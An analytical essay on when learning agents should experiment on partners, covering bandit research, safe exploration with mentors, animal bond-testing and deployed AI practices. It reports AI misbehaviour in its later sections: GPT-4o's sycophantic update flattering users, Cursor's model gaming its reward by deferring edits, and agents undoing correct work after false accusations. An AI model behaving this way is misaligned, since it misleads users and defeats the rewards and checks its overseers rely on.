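In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, a user's chance of leaving depends only on the latest recommendation. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, make it depend on the latest two. They assume that a worse experience never lowers the chance of leaving. Users who leave in their model end only that visit and may come back, but the same reasoning applies to a partner that leaves for good.

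Take their simplest case, in which a user leaves after two disliked items in a row and never otherwise. The system has a familiar kind of item that the user likes 90% of the time. Let V₁ be the number of liked items still to come, on average, if the user liked the last item, and V₀ the number if they did not. Then

V₁ = 0.9(1 + V₁) + 0.1V₀ and V₀ = 0.9(1 + V₁),

which gives V₁ = 99 and V₀ = 90.

Now suppose the system could try a new kind of item. There is a 10% chance that the user would like items of this kind 95% of the time and a 90% chance that they would never like them. If the user likes the first one, the system switches to the new kind. Otherwise it goes back to the familiar kind, if the user hasn't left. The table shows the expected number of liked items before the user leaves for good.

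| User's last experience | Keep to the familiar kind | Try the new kind now |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 99 | 119 |
| Disliked it | 90 | 38 |

If the trial fails with a satisfied user, the expected total drops from 99 to 90. If it fails with a dissatisfied user, the user leaves and the system loses everything. The trial is therefore worth making with a satisfied user if the new kind has more than about a 3% chance of being good, but with a dissatisfied user that chance must be above 24%. Giving the dissatisfied user a familiar item first, and making the trial only if they like that item, is better still and brings the expected total to 108.

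Yang and colleagues' algorithm, ULCB, applies this idea when the probabilities are unknown. It calculates each item's average rating and a margin of error, roughly √(log t / 2N) after t recommendations, N of them for that item. It adds the margin to the average for a satisfied user, which favours items it has rarely recommended, and subtracts it for a dissatisfied user, which favours items it has recommended often. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 were for a familiar item that users liked 88% of the time and 100 were for a newer item that they liked 80% of the time. A satisfied user would get the newer item, because its upper estimate is 0.99 against 0.94 for the familiar one, while a dissatisfied user would get the familiar item, because its lower estimate is 0.82 against 0.61.

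The algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and a refined version matches the best rate that any consistently good algorithm can reach in the long run. These results require that a trial lose more with a dissatisfied user than with a satisfied one. If the reverse is true, Yang and colleagues switch the two rules.

They simulated 20,000 visits with two kinds of item, which users liked 90% and 80% of the time. In one set of simulations, users left only after two disliked items in a row. In the other, they left 80% of the time after two disliked items, 20% after one liked and one disliked, and 10% after two liked. In both sets, the new algorithms had lower regret than the standard bandit methods they were based on, and far lower regret than Q-learning, a general-purpose method. The simulated users behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the results confirm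 the mathematics but are not evidence about real people.

For a purchasing agent, the lesson would be to try new terms after several smooth months and not in the month after a dispute.

### Partners who stay although they are harmed

This approach can go badly wrong if people don't leave when they are treated worse. A small supplier that sells most of its output to one company may have to tolerate late payments. An employee can't easily stop using software that their employer chose, and someone attached to a companion chatbot may stay even when its experiments upset them.

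If the users in the example never left, the system would lose only one point for each disliked item, so it would have no incentive to explore more cautiously with a dissatisfied user. Worse, a system that explores most with the users least likely to leave would experiment most on the people least able to leave. A low departure rate is therefore poor evidence that the experiments are harmless. Departures don't always indicate harm either, since a supplier may close an account because its owner is retiring.

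### Keeping close to a known baseline

Another way to protect a partnership is to limit how much exploration may cost in total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If the current website earns μ₀ per round on average, the total expected reward after t rounds must be at least

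(1 − α)μ₀t, for every t,

where α is 0.1 for this company. Each round with the current website earns more than the rule requires and adds αμ₀ to a budget that the company can spend on experiments.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the most promising option as an ordinary bandit algorithm would, but uses the current website instead if a cautious estimate shows that the choice might push the budget below zero. Saving up the whole budget first is simpler but multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount, apart from logarithmic factors. That amount is proportional to 1/α, so a rule that is twice as strict adds about twice as much regret. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

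For the purchasing agent, the protection depends on whose payoff the rule uses. If it uses the agent's own payoff, a late payment counts as a gain. If it uses the supplier's payoff, each punctual month adds 0.3 to the budget and a late payment uses up 2.7, so the agent has to pay on time for nine months before it may pay late once.

The rule also assumes that the default will always be available. Suppose the rule counts the agent's own payoff, and the supplier leaves after twelve punctual months and one late payment. The budget is then 5.9 points and falls by 2.7 a month. The agent can no longer rebuild it by paying on time, so it breaks the rule in the third month without a supplier. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses the related difficulty that, when actions change the situation, a policy's long-run average may be far from what it would earn starting from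 the learner's current situation.

A limit on the total loss also lets a learner build up slack and use it on several bad rounds in a row, which may be what drives a partner away. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule under which every round must reach the required share of the baseline. Applied to the supplier's payoff with α at 0.1, this rule would forbid the late payment but allow experiments that reduce the supplier's payoff by no more than 10% in any month. Permanently capping the total loss at a fixed number of points would be stricter in another way. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), a bandit learner that keeps its total loss relative to a fixed default within a constant must, in the worst case, fall behind some other option by an amount that grows in proportion to time.

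Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, makes conservative exploration less wasteful when the baseline's own value is uncertain. Separate safety margins for the baseline and the new option can count the same uncertainty twice, so Cheng directly estimates the difference between the two options' values. In experiments, this greatly reduced how often the learner had to fall back on the baseline.

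*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show users two options and ask which they prefer. It requires the total score of the better option in each pair to stay above a set share of the baseline's total. When the total has no room left to fall, the algorithm pairs the baseline with an option whose quality is uncertain, because pairing the baseline with itself would be safe but would teach the system nothing. In simulations, both of the paper's algorithms met the requirement in every round but had somewhat higher regret than the unconstrained versions, which violated it early on in nearly all settings. A supplier can't choose between two outcomes in this way, because each invoice is paid only once, either late or on time.

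### Asking before an act that may be irreversible

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that research on safe fallbacks usually assumes a limit on the harm any one step can do. If a single step can end the partnership, small risks add up. An agent with a 1% risk each month of losing its supplier has only a 55% chance of still having it after five years.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding an irreparable mistake in each round to get the overall chance of avoiding one, and let the learner ask a mentor what to do. For the purchasing agent, the mentor could be a finance manager who knows the supplier. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's way of deciding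 is simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, a learner can bring both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking towards zero as the planned period grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to learners that also aim for high rewards. Before each action, the algorithm checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If so, it takes the action, and if not, it asks the mentor and follows the advice.

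The number of questions can still be very large, growing as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions require about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which nobody yet knows how to build for realistic situations. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor's performance. If the finance manager always pays on time, the agent will learn to do the same and never discover that the supplier would have accepted later payment.

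Language-model agents have recently become much better at checking before they act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, depending on what their search returned.

| Search result | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra |
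|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search showed a count of two, the newest models always looked up the second reservation and then held back. But without any sign of a second reservation, they nearly always went ahead. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can be more careful in the dangerous case than in the safe one if everything it can read is the same in both. The purchasing agent faces this problem too, because its record of prompt shipments doesn't show whether the supplier would leave over a late payment. An agent that asks only when the record contains a warning would not ask here, so the purchasing agent would need a standing rule to ask before any departure from the agreed terms.

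A one-line instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' 54% rate to 9%, but it also made them less willing to act when only one reservation matched. A check in the surrounding software can be narrower. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

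People also seem to want confirmation for such actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants withdrew trust or demanded confirmation for a task that was hard to reverse and visible to outsiders. The study could not separate the effects of these two features. High stakes alone did not produce this response.

A software check protects a partnership only if somebody has listed the right actions. Deleting a folder is an obvious one, but the list also has to include actions that a partner might leave over, even when the agent can undo the action itself. For example, a company that pays a supplier late can send the money the next day with interest, but it may not be able to reverse the supplier's decision to leave.

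## When continued exploration helps a partnership

A purchasing agent that never departs from the agreed terms would avoid every loss calculated so far, but a partnership without experiments has other losses, which are easy to miss because nobody complains about them. Suppose the supplier would accept payment a month later in return for larger orders, and this would raise each side's earnings from 3 points a month to 3.5. At a discount factor of 0.95, each side gives up 10 points by never finding out. One late payment to a tit-for-tat supplier loses the pair 1.95 points. If it revealed the better terms, and they took effect in the third month, the pair would gain 18.05 points. The experiment is therefore worthwhile for the pair if the chance that such terms exist is above about 11%.

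An agent that never experiments can also miss a change in what its partner needs, as in the earlier example of the supplier's new owners. The case for exploring is strongest after cooperation breaks down. If the agent and a tit-for-tat supplier have fallen into mutual defection, each earns 1 point a month as long as they keep copying each other. Suppose the agent pays on time for two months without waiting for the supplier to cooperate first. If the supplier plays tit-for-tat, cooperation returns in the second month and the agent gains 37 points. If the supplier always defects, the agent loses 1.95 points and can then stop. A selfish agent should try this if it sees more than a 5% chance that the supplier will respond.

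### Learning what a partner can do

An agent looking for better terms can often just ask. Asking fails when neither side can describe the improvement before trying it. *Building Routines* (Chassang 2008, a working paper published in final form in 2010) covers this situation. One of its examples is a new plant manager who wants the production line running but doesn't know which repairs the maintenance team can carry out, or when.

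In each period, the manager decides whether to work with the team, which costs the manager k and gives the team π. Each action is then possible with probability p, and the team chooses among those that are. A real repair costs the team c and benefits the manager with probability q. Tinkering with the machine to look busy costs the team nothing and never helps. The team knows which actions are real repairs, but the manager sees only what the team did and whether it worked.

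When an unfamiliar repair fails, the manager can't tell whether the team made a real effort. If the manager overlooked all such failures, the team would do better by tinkering. The manager therefore has to stop working with the team for a while after some failures, even though the team was working honestly and the interruption hurts both sides. Once a repair has worked, the manager knows it is real and has no reason to punish the team if it fails later.

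Chassang works out when this punishment is unavoidable. Suppose the manager already recognises N real repairs and never punishes the team when a new one fails. A team that only tinkers then earns π each period until a recognised repair is possible and the team doesn't do it. This is worth

V(N) = π / (1 − δ(1 − p)^N).

If V* is the most the team could earn by cooperating, the manager can't learn a new repair without risking punishment when

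δ(V* − V(N)) < c.

For example, let π be 1, δ 0.9, p 0.2, c 5 and V* 8.

| Repairs the manager recognises | Value of tinkering | Most the team can gain later by being honest | Is punishment unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −1.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.9 | Not necessarily |

The more repairs the manager recognises, the sooner they can catch a team that tinkers. A partnership is therefore most fragile while the partners are learning their first few ways of cooperating. A failed experiment can interrupt the work at that stage but would not in a familiar routine.

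This affects when the partners should stop exploring. Suppose both know that exactly two real repairs exist, and the manager has recognised the less useful one. Efficient partners keep looking for the better repair if it is much more useful, but never look for it if the difference is small enough. This is because the benefit of finding it shrinks with the difference, while the expected loss from punishing failed attempts does not. Which repair the manager recognises first depends on which happened to be possible early on, so two identical partnerships can permanently settle into different routines.

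Chassang's model sometimes supports stopping more than exploring, since a mediocre routine can be the best that two sensible partners can achieve. However, the proof that routines differ permanently applies only when the better repair is slightly better, so it does not justify missing a large improvement. The roles also differ from those in the purchasing example. In the model, the side that already knows the answer makes the unfamiliar move, and the side that is learning does the punishing. When the agent pays late, the agent wants to learn, but the supplier, like the manager in the model, has to interpret an unfamiliar action with a bad result.

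### Searching together

Partners need less punishment if they start out equally ignorant and can pay each other. Angelucci and Orzach (2025), in *Multi-Project Collaborations*, study two firms that can work together in several areas, such as different product lines. In each period and each area, they can do nothing, try a new project or continue with a known one. A project needs both firms and costs each of them c per period. Only one firm benefits, and they learn which one and by how much when they first try the project. The firm that benefits can compensate the other but is not required to.

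The firms can rely on a project only if their future together is worth more than what one of them could save by backing out. If there is one area and the project is worth v per period, this means

c ≤ δ(v − 2c)/(1 − δ), or v ≥ c(1 + δ)/δ.

In the paper's illustration, c is 1, δ is 1/3, and project values have a minimum of 1 and an average of 3. A single owner of both firms would stop searching at the first project worth about 3.3 or more, which would take about three trials on average. Two separate firms have to keep searching until they find a project worth at least 4, which takes between four and five trials on average. They pass over a project worth 3.5, although both could profit from it, because it isn't valuable enough to stop them from cheating.

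A lack of trust therefore has opposite effects on exploration in the two models. The partners in Chassang's model may stop early because each failed trial risks a punishment, while the firms in Angelucci and Orzach's model have to search longer because a modest discovery can't sustain the partnership.

Working in several areas changes the stopping rule, because a firm that cheats in one area loses the benefits of all of them. With two areas and the same numbers, the firms can stop searching permanently once each area has a project worth at least 3.3 and the two average at least 4. If their best projects are worth 3.5 each, they can rely on only one at a time, so they use one and keep searching in the other area. If they find a project worth 4.6 there, the average rises to 4.05 and they can keep both. The firms may also use a project temporarily, or return to one they had rejected.

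Firms that succeed in one area may stop exploring too soon. The prospect of further discoveries is part of what they would lose by cheating. Once they settle on a project in one area, they have less to lose and may no longer be able to cooperate in exploring another. In some versions of the model, they leave an area permanently unused, although both would gain if they could trust each other to work on it.

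If there are many possible areas and the firms are only moderately patient, starting with a few works best. Angelucci and Orzach quote an executive at a Toyota supplier who recalled starting with one component and receiving orders for more as the supplier improved. They also describe an alliance that Ericsson and Cisco announced in 2015. The partners' sales teams tended to sell their own equipment first, and by 2017 the partners had cut the alliance back to a few product combinations. Both cases are consistent with the model but could have other explanations.

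For the purchasing agent, the most important difference between a trial and a probe is that neither firm can start a trial alone. The supplier knows it is taking part in an experiment and can decline, so it never has to work out why its partner has suddenly behaved differently.

### How much randomness cooperation can stand

In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated two learners that keep exploring without agreeing on anything. The learners' world is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, they play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. Any defection degrades the world, and both players then earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance each round. The discount factor is 0.9.

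The learners explore because they receive a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, and a parameter η sets its size. If z is the logarithm of the odds that a learner cooperates, and D is how much more cooperating is currently worth than defecting, then z changes at the rate

D − ηz.

The second term steadily weakens any preference for cooperation or defection unless current payoffs keep renewing it. Solving the paper's equations for the four values of η that Geng and colleagues illustrate gives the following long-run behaviour in the prosperous state.

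| η | How often the learners end up cooperating | Does the starting point matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost always, or about 13% of the time | Yes |
| 1.5 | Almost always | No |
| 3 | Almost always, or about half the time | Yes |
| 5.5 | About half the time | No |

When the bonus for unpredictability is 0.5, learners that start with a strong habit of defecting keep defecting, and only about half of all starting points lead to cooperation. At 1.5, even habitual defectors try cooperating often enough to learn that a prosperous world is worth preserving. At 5.5, the bonus is so large that the learners choose almost at random.

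The same weakening of old preferences can help a learner notice that its partner has changed. An old preference loses about 63% of its strength over a time of 1/η unless recent payoffs support it. The phase-based learner described earlier does not weaken old preferences in this way, so twenty years of bad results could outweigh its first good experience with a supplier's new owners.

The learners in this game don't hold past defections against each other, though. They respond only to the state of the world, which recovers at the same rate whatever they did to degrade it, and neither can leave. The results are good evidence that exploration can break a habit of defection, but they provide little evidence about how a single probe affects a trusting partner.

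In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made each learner's exploration depend on its reputation. They placed 40,000 learners on a 200 × 200 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1, defecting against a cooperator paid 1.6, and everything else paid 0. Reputation ranged from 0 to 100, rising when a learner cooperated and falling when it defected. In the main simulations, reputation made up 60% of what the learners tried to maximise and payoffs 40%. The learning rate and the discount factor were both 0.8, and each simulation ran for 100,000 steps.

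Cooperation was higher than with a fixed exploration rate when learners explored more if their reputation was below their neighbours' average and less if it was above. The reverse arrangement reduced cooperation. With a baseline rate of 2% and the strongest link to reputation, a learner 50 points below the average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above explores about 0.3% of the time. A learner with a bad reputation usually has a habit of defecting, so when it explores it may cooperate and begin to repair its reputation. A learner with a good reputation is more likely to damage it by exploring. The direction of the effect was the same when reputation guided exploration but had no value of its own.

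Li and colleagues also varied the baseline exploration rate. Raising it slightly from a very low level increased cooperation a little, because learners corrected early mistakes. Intermediate rates did the most harm, since random defections kept breaking up groups of cooperators. Cooperation rose again towards 50% as the rate approached 100%, but only because learners that choose at random cooperate half the time. Intermediate rates did less harm when the rules tripled both the reputation a high-ranking learner lost by defecting and the reputation a low-ranking one gained by cooperating.

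In both studies, a little exploration helps, while a lot leaves behaviour close to random. Intermediate exploration is best in one study and worst in the other, but the two scales measure different things, so these results need not conflict. The learners on the grid also had unusually limited memory. Each based its choice on its own last move and not on what its neighbours had done, so it could not retaliate against a particular neighbour. Random defections might well do more harm among partners that can retaliate.

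Li and colleagues' result is mostly compatible with the advice, from the research on departing users, to try new things while a partner is satisfied. The right choice depends on whether an experiment would make the agent a better or worse partner. A purchasing agent with a perfect record should be reluctant to try paying late, but it can use the goodwill to suggest a new product. An agent with a poor record risks little by trying a few punctual payments and could gain a lot.

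### Tests of a bond

Some biologists think that animals test their partners to learn about the relationship itself. Zahavi argued that an animal receiving a signal can never be sure whether its interests conflict with the signaller's, so it should check that the signal is reliable. He also argued that signals are reliable because they burden the signaller. The idea of bond-testing, mentioned earlier in the discussion of teasing apes, goes back to Zahavi's 1977 paper *The testing of a bond*. On this reasoning, a companion's tolerance of a burden is more convincing than a friendly gesture that takes no effort.

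Some of the strangest candidates are games played by white-faced capuchin monkeys. The Lomas Barbudal Monkey Project's *Social Traditions* page describes an adult male, Napoleon, who held a tuft of a juvenile's hair in his mouth while the juvenile, Jade, tried to get it back. When Jade began to lose interest, Napoleon showed him the remaining hair. Other pairs pass a stick or a piece of fruit from mouth to mouth, and neither monkey eats it at the end. In another game, one monkey leaves its fingers in its partner's mouth.

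Researchers disagree about what these games achieve. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* (2024), a review of hormones and social behaviour, says that the games seem only to strengthen existing relationships, although it also describes them as a test of the bond. Observers who watched capuchins for 9,260 hours concluded that the rituals test bonds but do not strengthen them. Pairs that performed more rituals did not spend more time together, but they had somewhat better relationships and formed alliances more often. These correlations can't show whether a successful test improves a relationship or only good friends dare to take it.

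The same uncertainty affects research on baboons. Male baboons greet each other with risky contact, such as touching the genitals. Male Guinea baboons are more likely to exchange the most intense greetings if they already have a strong relationship, which is what we would expect if these greetings were a test too dangerous to try on a stranger. But *Male‐Male Greeting Behavior Observed in Chacma Baboons* (2025) lists other explanations that researchers have suggested for greetings between male primates, including reducing tension, confirming rank and coordinating action.

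Animals that don't know each other may start with smaller risks. *Monk parakeets ‘test the waters’ when forming new relationships* (2025) reports that when researchers introduced unfamiliar monk parakeets, the birds tended to spend time close together before they touched. This sequence was more common between strangers than between familiar birds, and more common than expected by chance. Previously, compelling evidence of this gradual approach had come only from vampire bats. The parakeets were gathering information without first breaking any pattern of cooperation, and could stop at any stage.

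People also test each other, often without saying so. The communication researchers Baxter and Wilmot studied these "secret tests" in 1984. *The Dark Side of Interpersonal Communication*, a textbook chapter from Milne Publishing, explains that partners early in a relationship may not agree on what it is but feel unable to discuss it directly. They therefore use indirect methods, such as provoking jealousy, making excessive demands or deliberately behaving badly.

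In a later survey of 226 people in romantic relationships, who reported 1,025 such tests, people whose courtship had progressed further reported less testing, and people who were more jealous reported more. If the tests reliably built trust, one might expect secure couples to use them often. Couples may stop testing because they have learned what they needed to know, or testing may mainly be a symptom of doubt. The survey does not show that the tests caused either the progress or the jealousy.

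### What the tested partner learns

A test gives both sides information, and it can raise one side's trust while lowering the other's. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its supplier is lenient and a 40% chance that it plays tit-for-tat. The agent pays late, the next shipment arrives promptly, and the agent is now certain that the supplier is lenient. The supplier, meanwhile, was 95% confident that the agent was a dependable customer, who pays late by accident in 1% of months, and not an opportunist who does so in 25%. After the late payment, its confidence is

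(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43.

The agent has learned that it can trust the supplier, but the way it found out gave the supplier a reason to distrust it. If the agent later admits that the payment was a test, the supplier also learns that a year of prompt shipments had not been enough to satisfy the agent.

A better way to test a partner may be to take the risk oneself, as a capuchin does when it puts its fingers in another's mouth. A partner that doesn't bite has shown restraint without suffering any harm. The closest equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to pay for one order in advance. A supplier that then ships promptly has passed up a chance to cheat, and it has also seen the agent rely on it. Such a test can plausibly raise trust on both sides, because each has done something that an untrustworthy or suspicious partner would probably have avoided.

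However, paying in advance shows only whether the supplier will take advantage of trust. An agent that needs to know whether the supplier will tolerate a late payment has to ask or pay late.

### What separates helpful from harmful exploration

The size of the possible improvement matters most when the partner's tolerance is uncertain. The example at the start of this section assumed a tit-for-tat supplier, and the late payment was worthwhile for the pair if there was at least an 11% chance that better terms existed. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier is a grim trigger instead, the expected loss rises from 1.95 to about 9 points, and the chance of better terms must be above 50%. A small risk of permanent damage can therefore rule out an experiment that would be sensible with a forgiving partner.

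Both sides also have to be able to use the improvement. Angelucci and Orzach's firms can share the proceeds of a discovery, but an agent that learns only how much lateness its supplier will tolerate can use that knowledge mainly in ways that harm the supplier.

Exploration is safer when it adds cooperation than when it withdraws it. Habitual defectors recover by trying to cooperate, the firms search by starting new projects, and the parakeets approach each other gradually. The late payment, by contrast, takes away something the supplier already relies on. When an experiment has to disturb a working routine, the partner should be able to distinguish it from cheating. Otherwise, the partner may have to punish the experimenter, just as the plant manager punishes an honest team.

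Finally, exploration has to be rare enough that the partner can still depend on the agent's usual behaviour. The right rate is higher after a breakdown, when there is little cooperation to lose, and lower once a good routine is in place. It shouldn't fall to zero if the partner's needs can change, but most of the remaining exploration can be offers the partner is free to refuse.

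## When a deployed agent should experiment on its partner

Companies that run AI products rarely ask users' permission before experimenting on them. They learn from millions of people by comparing versions of a model, training on people's reactions and keeping a memory of each user. Some of this involves trials within a single relationship, while the rest only averages results across many relationships.

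### How deployed systems learn from their users

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a test that missed a serious problem. OpenAI had trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by overall ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

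In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery may earn a good rating today but lose the user's trust months later, which a short test would not detect.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 95 out of 100 users gain 1 point each from an update and the other five lose 10 points each. The average gain is 0.45 points, so the update passes the test.

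*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on live use. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks for faults and releases the result. A cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could in principle use more than 30 versions in a week. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

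Each cycle uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) because individual reactions are noisy, so one programmer's annoyance has almost no effect on the next version. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring the learning closer to a single partnership.

A memory of each user concerns one relationship, but it usually draws on past events. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, ChatGPT now writes a summary of the information it has about a user, which the user can read and correct. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and preferences and reorganises its memory. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or review the changes first.

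| Practice | What a user may experience | What the company or agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison test | A different version from other users | Which version does better on average |
| Training on live use | Unusual responses and frequent new versions | Which behaviour earns more reward on average |
| Memory of each user | Responses shaped by past conversations | What this user has said, done or preferred |

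None of these companies describes an agent that breaks a pattern with one user to learn how that user will react. But in a comparison test, each person in the test group sees a familiar assistant suddenly behave differently. If that person relied on the old behaviour, the company has run a probe, even though it measures the difference between two groups and learns almost nothing about that person.

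Users and the company that deployed the agent may both be unable to tell an experiment from a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse for some users in March and April 2026. The first lowered the model's default reasoning effort. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The third limited the length of responses. Anthropic reversed or fixed the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days, respectively.

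The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic meant all three changes as improvements, not probes, but anyone running a probe on the same customers that month would have had trouble interpreting the result.

### The argument for asking first

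The case against probing without permission has three premises.

1. The partner bears a cost.
2. The partner has not accepted that cost.
3. The agent can usually get the information in another way.

Whether an agent should experiment on its partner also depends on a moral principle. Most people would accept that nobody should burden a partner to get information without the partner's agreement when there is another way to get it. If that is right, an agent should not normally probe without permission.

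A common reply to the first premise is that some variation is unavoidable, since banks delay transfers and a language model may word the same answer differently from one day to the next. But unavoidable delays don't justify adding deliberate ones. If bank errors delay 1% of monthly payments, the supplier sees about one late payment in eight years, and one deliberate delay a year would raise that to about nine. The reply works better for trials that stay within ordinary variation, such as a slightly different phrase in an email, which don't need permission because they leave the partner no worse off.

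The second premise fails if the partner agreed in advance. OpenAI may train its models on a person's chats and saved memories if that person has left on the setting that allows it, though by default it does not train on business and education customers' content. Leaving the setting on allows the company to learn from records, but it doesn't follow that the person has agreed to let an agent provoke them to see what they do.

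Asking permission every time would take up a lot of people's attention, and the answers might mean little. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests to act. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, experimenters replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the figures to support replacing such requests with an automatic check, but the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get bored.

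This is a good objection to frequent requests, but it is weaker against a single request. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the rejection rate suggests that people read them. An agent could therefore ask once for permission to run trials for a year, and state what it may try, how much the partner could lose and how to stop the trials.

Requests can also serve the agent more than the partner. Cursor's model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. When Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits, they changed the reward.

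One objection to the third premise is that announcing a test may change what it measures. A supplier that knows Friday's payment will be late as a test might be unusually patient, or complain loudly to discourage late payments in future. In the study of dangerous commands, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Similarly, the purchasing agent and the supplier could agree to one late payment in the coming year without naming the month. Even then, the supplier would know that any late payment might be the agreed one, so its reaction would reveal little about how it responds to an unexpected delay.

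How much this distortion matters depends on how the agent plans to use the result. If it wants to pay later as a regular arrangement, the supplier will know about the new terms when they begin, so the agent should measure its reaction to an announced trial. The distortion is serious only if the agent needs to know how the supplier would react to a late payment it wasn't told about. An agent that means to exploit the supplier needs to know that, but an honest agent that is only planning for accidents can look up what happened after an earlier bank error, or ask the supplier what it would do after one.

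Because the third premise contains the word "usually", the argument supports a default rather than a ban. Suppose an assistant suspects that its user no longer reads a weekly summary. The user might claim to read it out of politeness, and the assistant may have no record of whether they open it. Leaving out one summary would settle the question, and the assistant could send it as soon as the user asked. This probe seems acceptable because the loss is tiny and it is the user who would benefit from a shorter inbox. It would not be acceptable if the summary sometimes contained a deadline.

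### What the alternatives give up

Every alternative to an unannounced probe leaves some questions unanswered.

| Alternative | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | Truth that the partner would rather hide or does not know |
| Learning from records or simulation | Evidence about reactions to anything new |
| Small, reversible trials | Evidence about large or lasting changes |
| Announced trials | Evidence about reactions to surprises |
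| A limit on trials per partner | Precision about any one partner |
| Stopping when results are good enough | Better outcomes that it has not yet found |

Partners tend to answer direct questions strategically when their interests differ from the agent's. A supplier that could accept later payment will often refuse because it would rather have the money now. The agent can get a more informative answer by offering something in return, such as larger orders. People also tend to comment on the problem in front of them. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default effort after users complained about long waits, then restored it after users said they preferred a more intelligent default. The complaints about waits were sincere, but they did not show how much quality users would give up for speed.

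An agent can reread its records of past interactions any number of times without asking anything more of the partner. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that dreaming can draw on up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original memory intact, so a developer can undo a bad revision. But if all twelve payments on record were on time, rereading them won't show the agent what happens when a payment is late.

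Agents also overlook answers they already have. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own 2026 scores for ChatGPT's memory as 82.8% for recalling facts and 71.3% for following preferences, both much better than the year before. A user who has already stated a preference could reasonably object to a trial that the assistant runs only because it overlooked that preference.

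An agent can make its mistakes on a simulated partner instead of a real one, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer a coding model works on is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated supplier has whatever strategy its designer gave it, so the agent can't learn from it whether the real supplier plays grim trigger. But the simulation can show how much the agent would lose if the real supplier did, which may be enough to rule out a trial with the real one.

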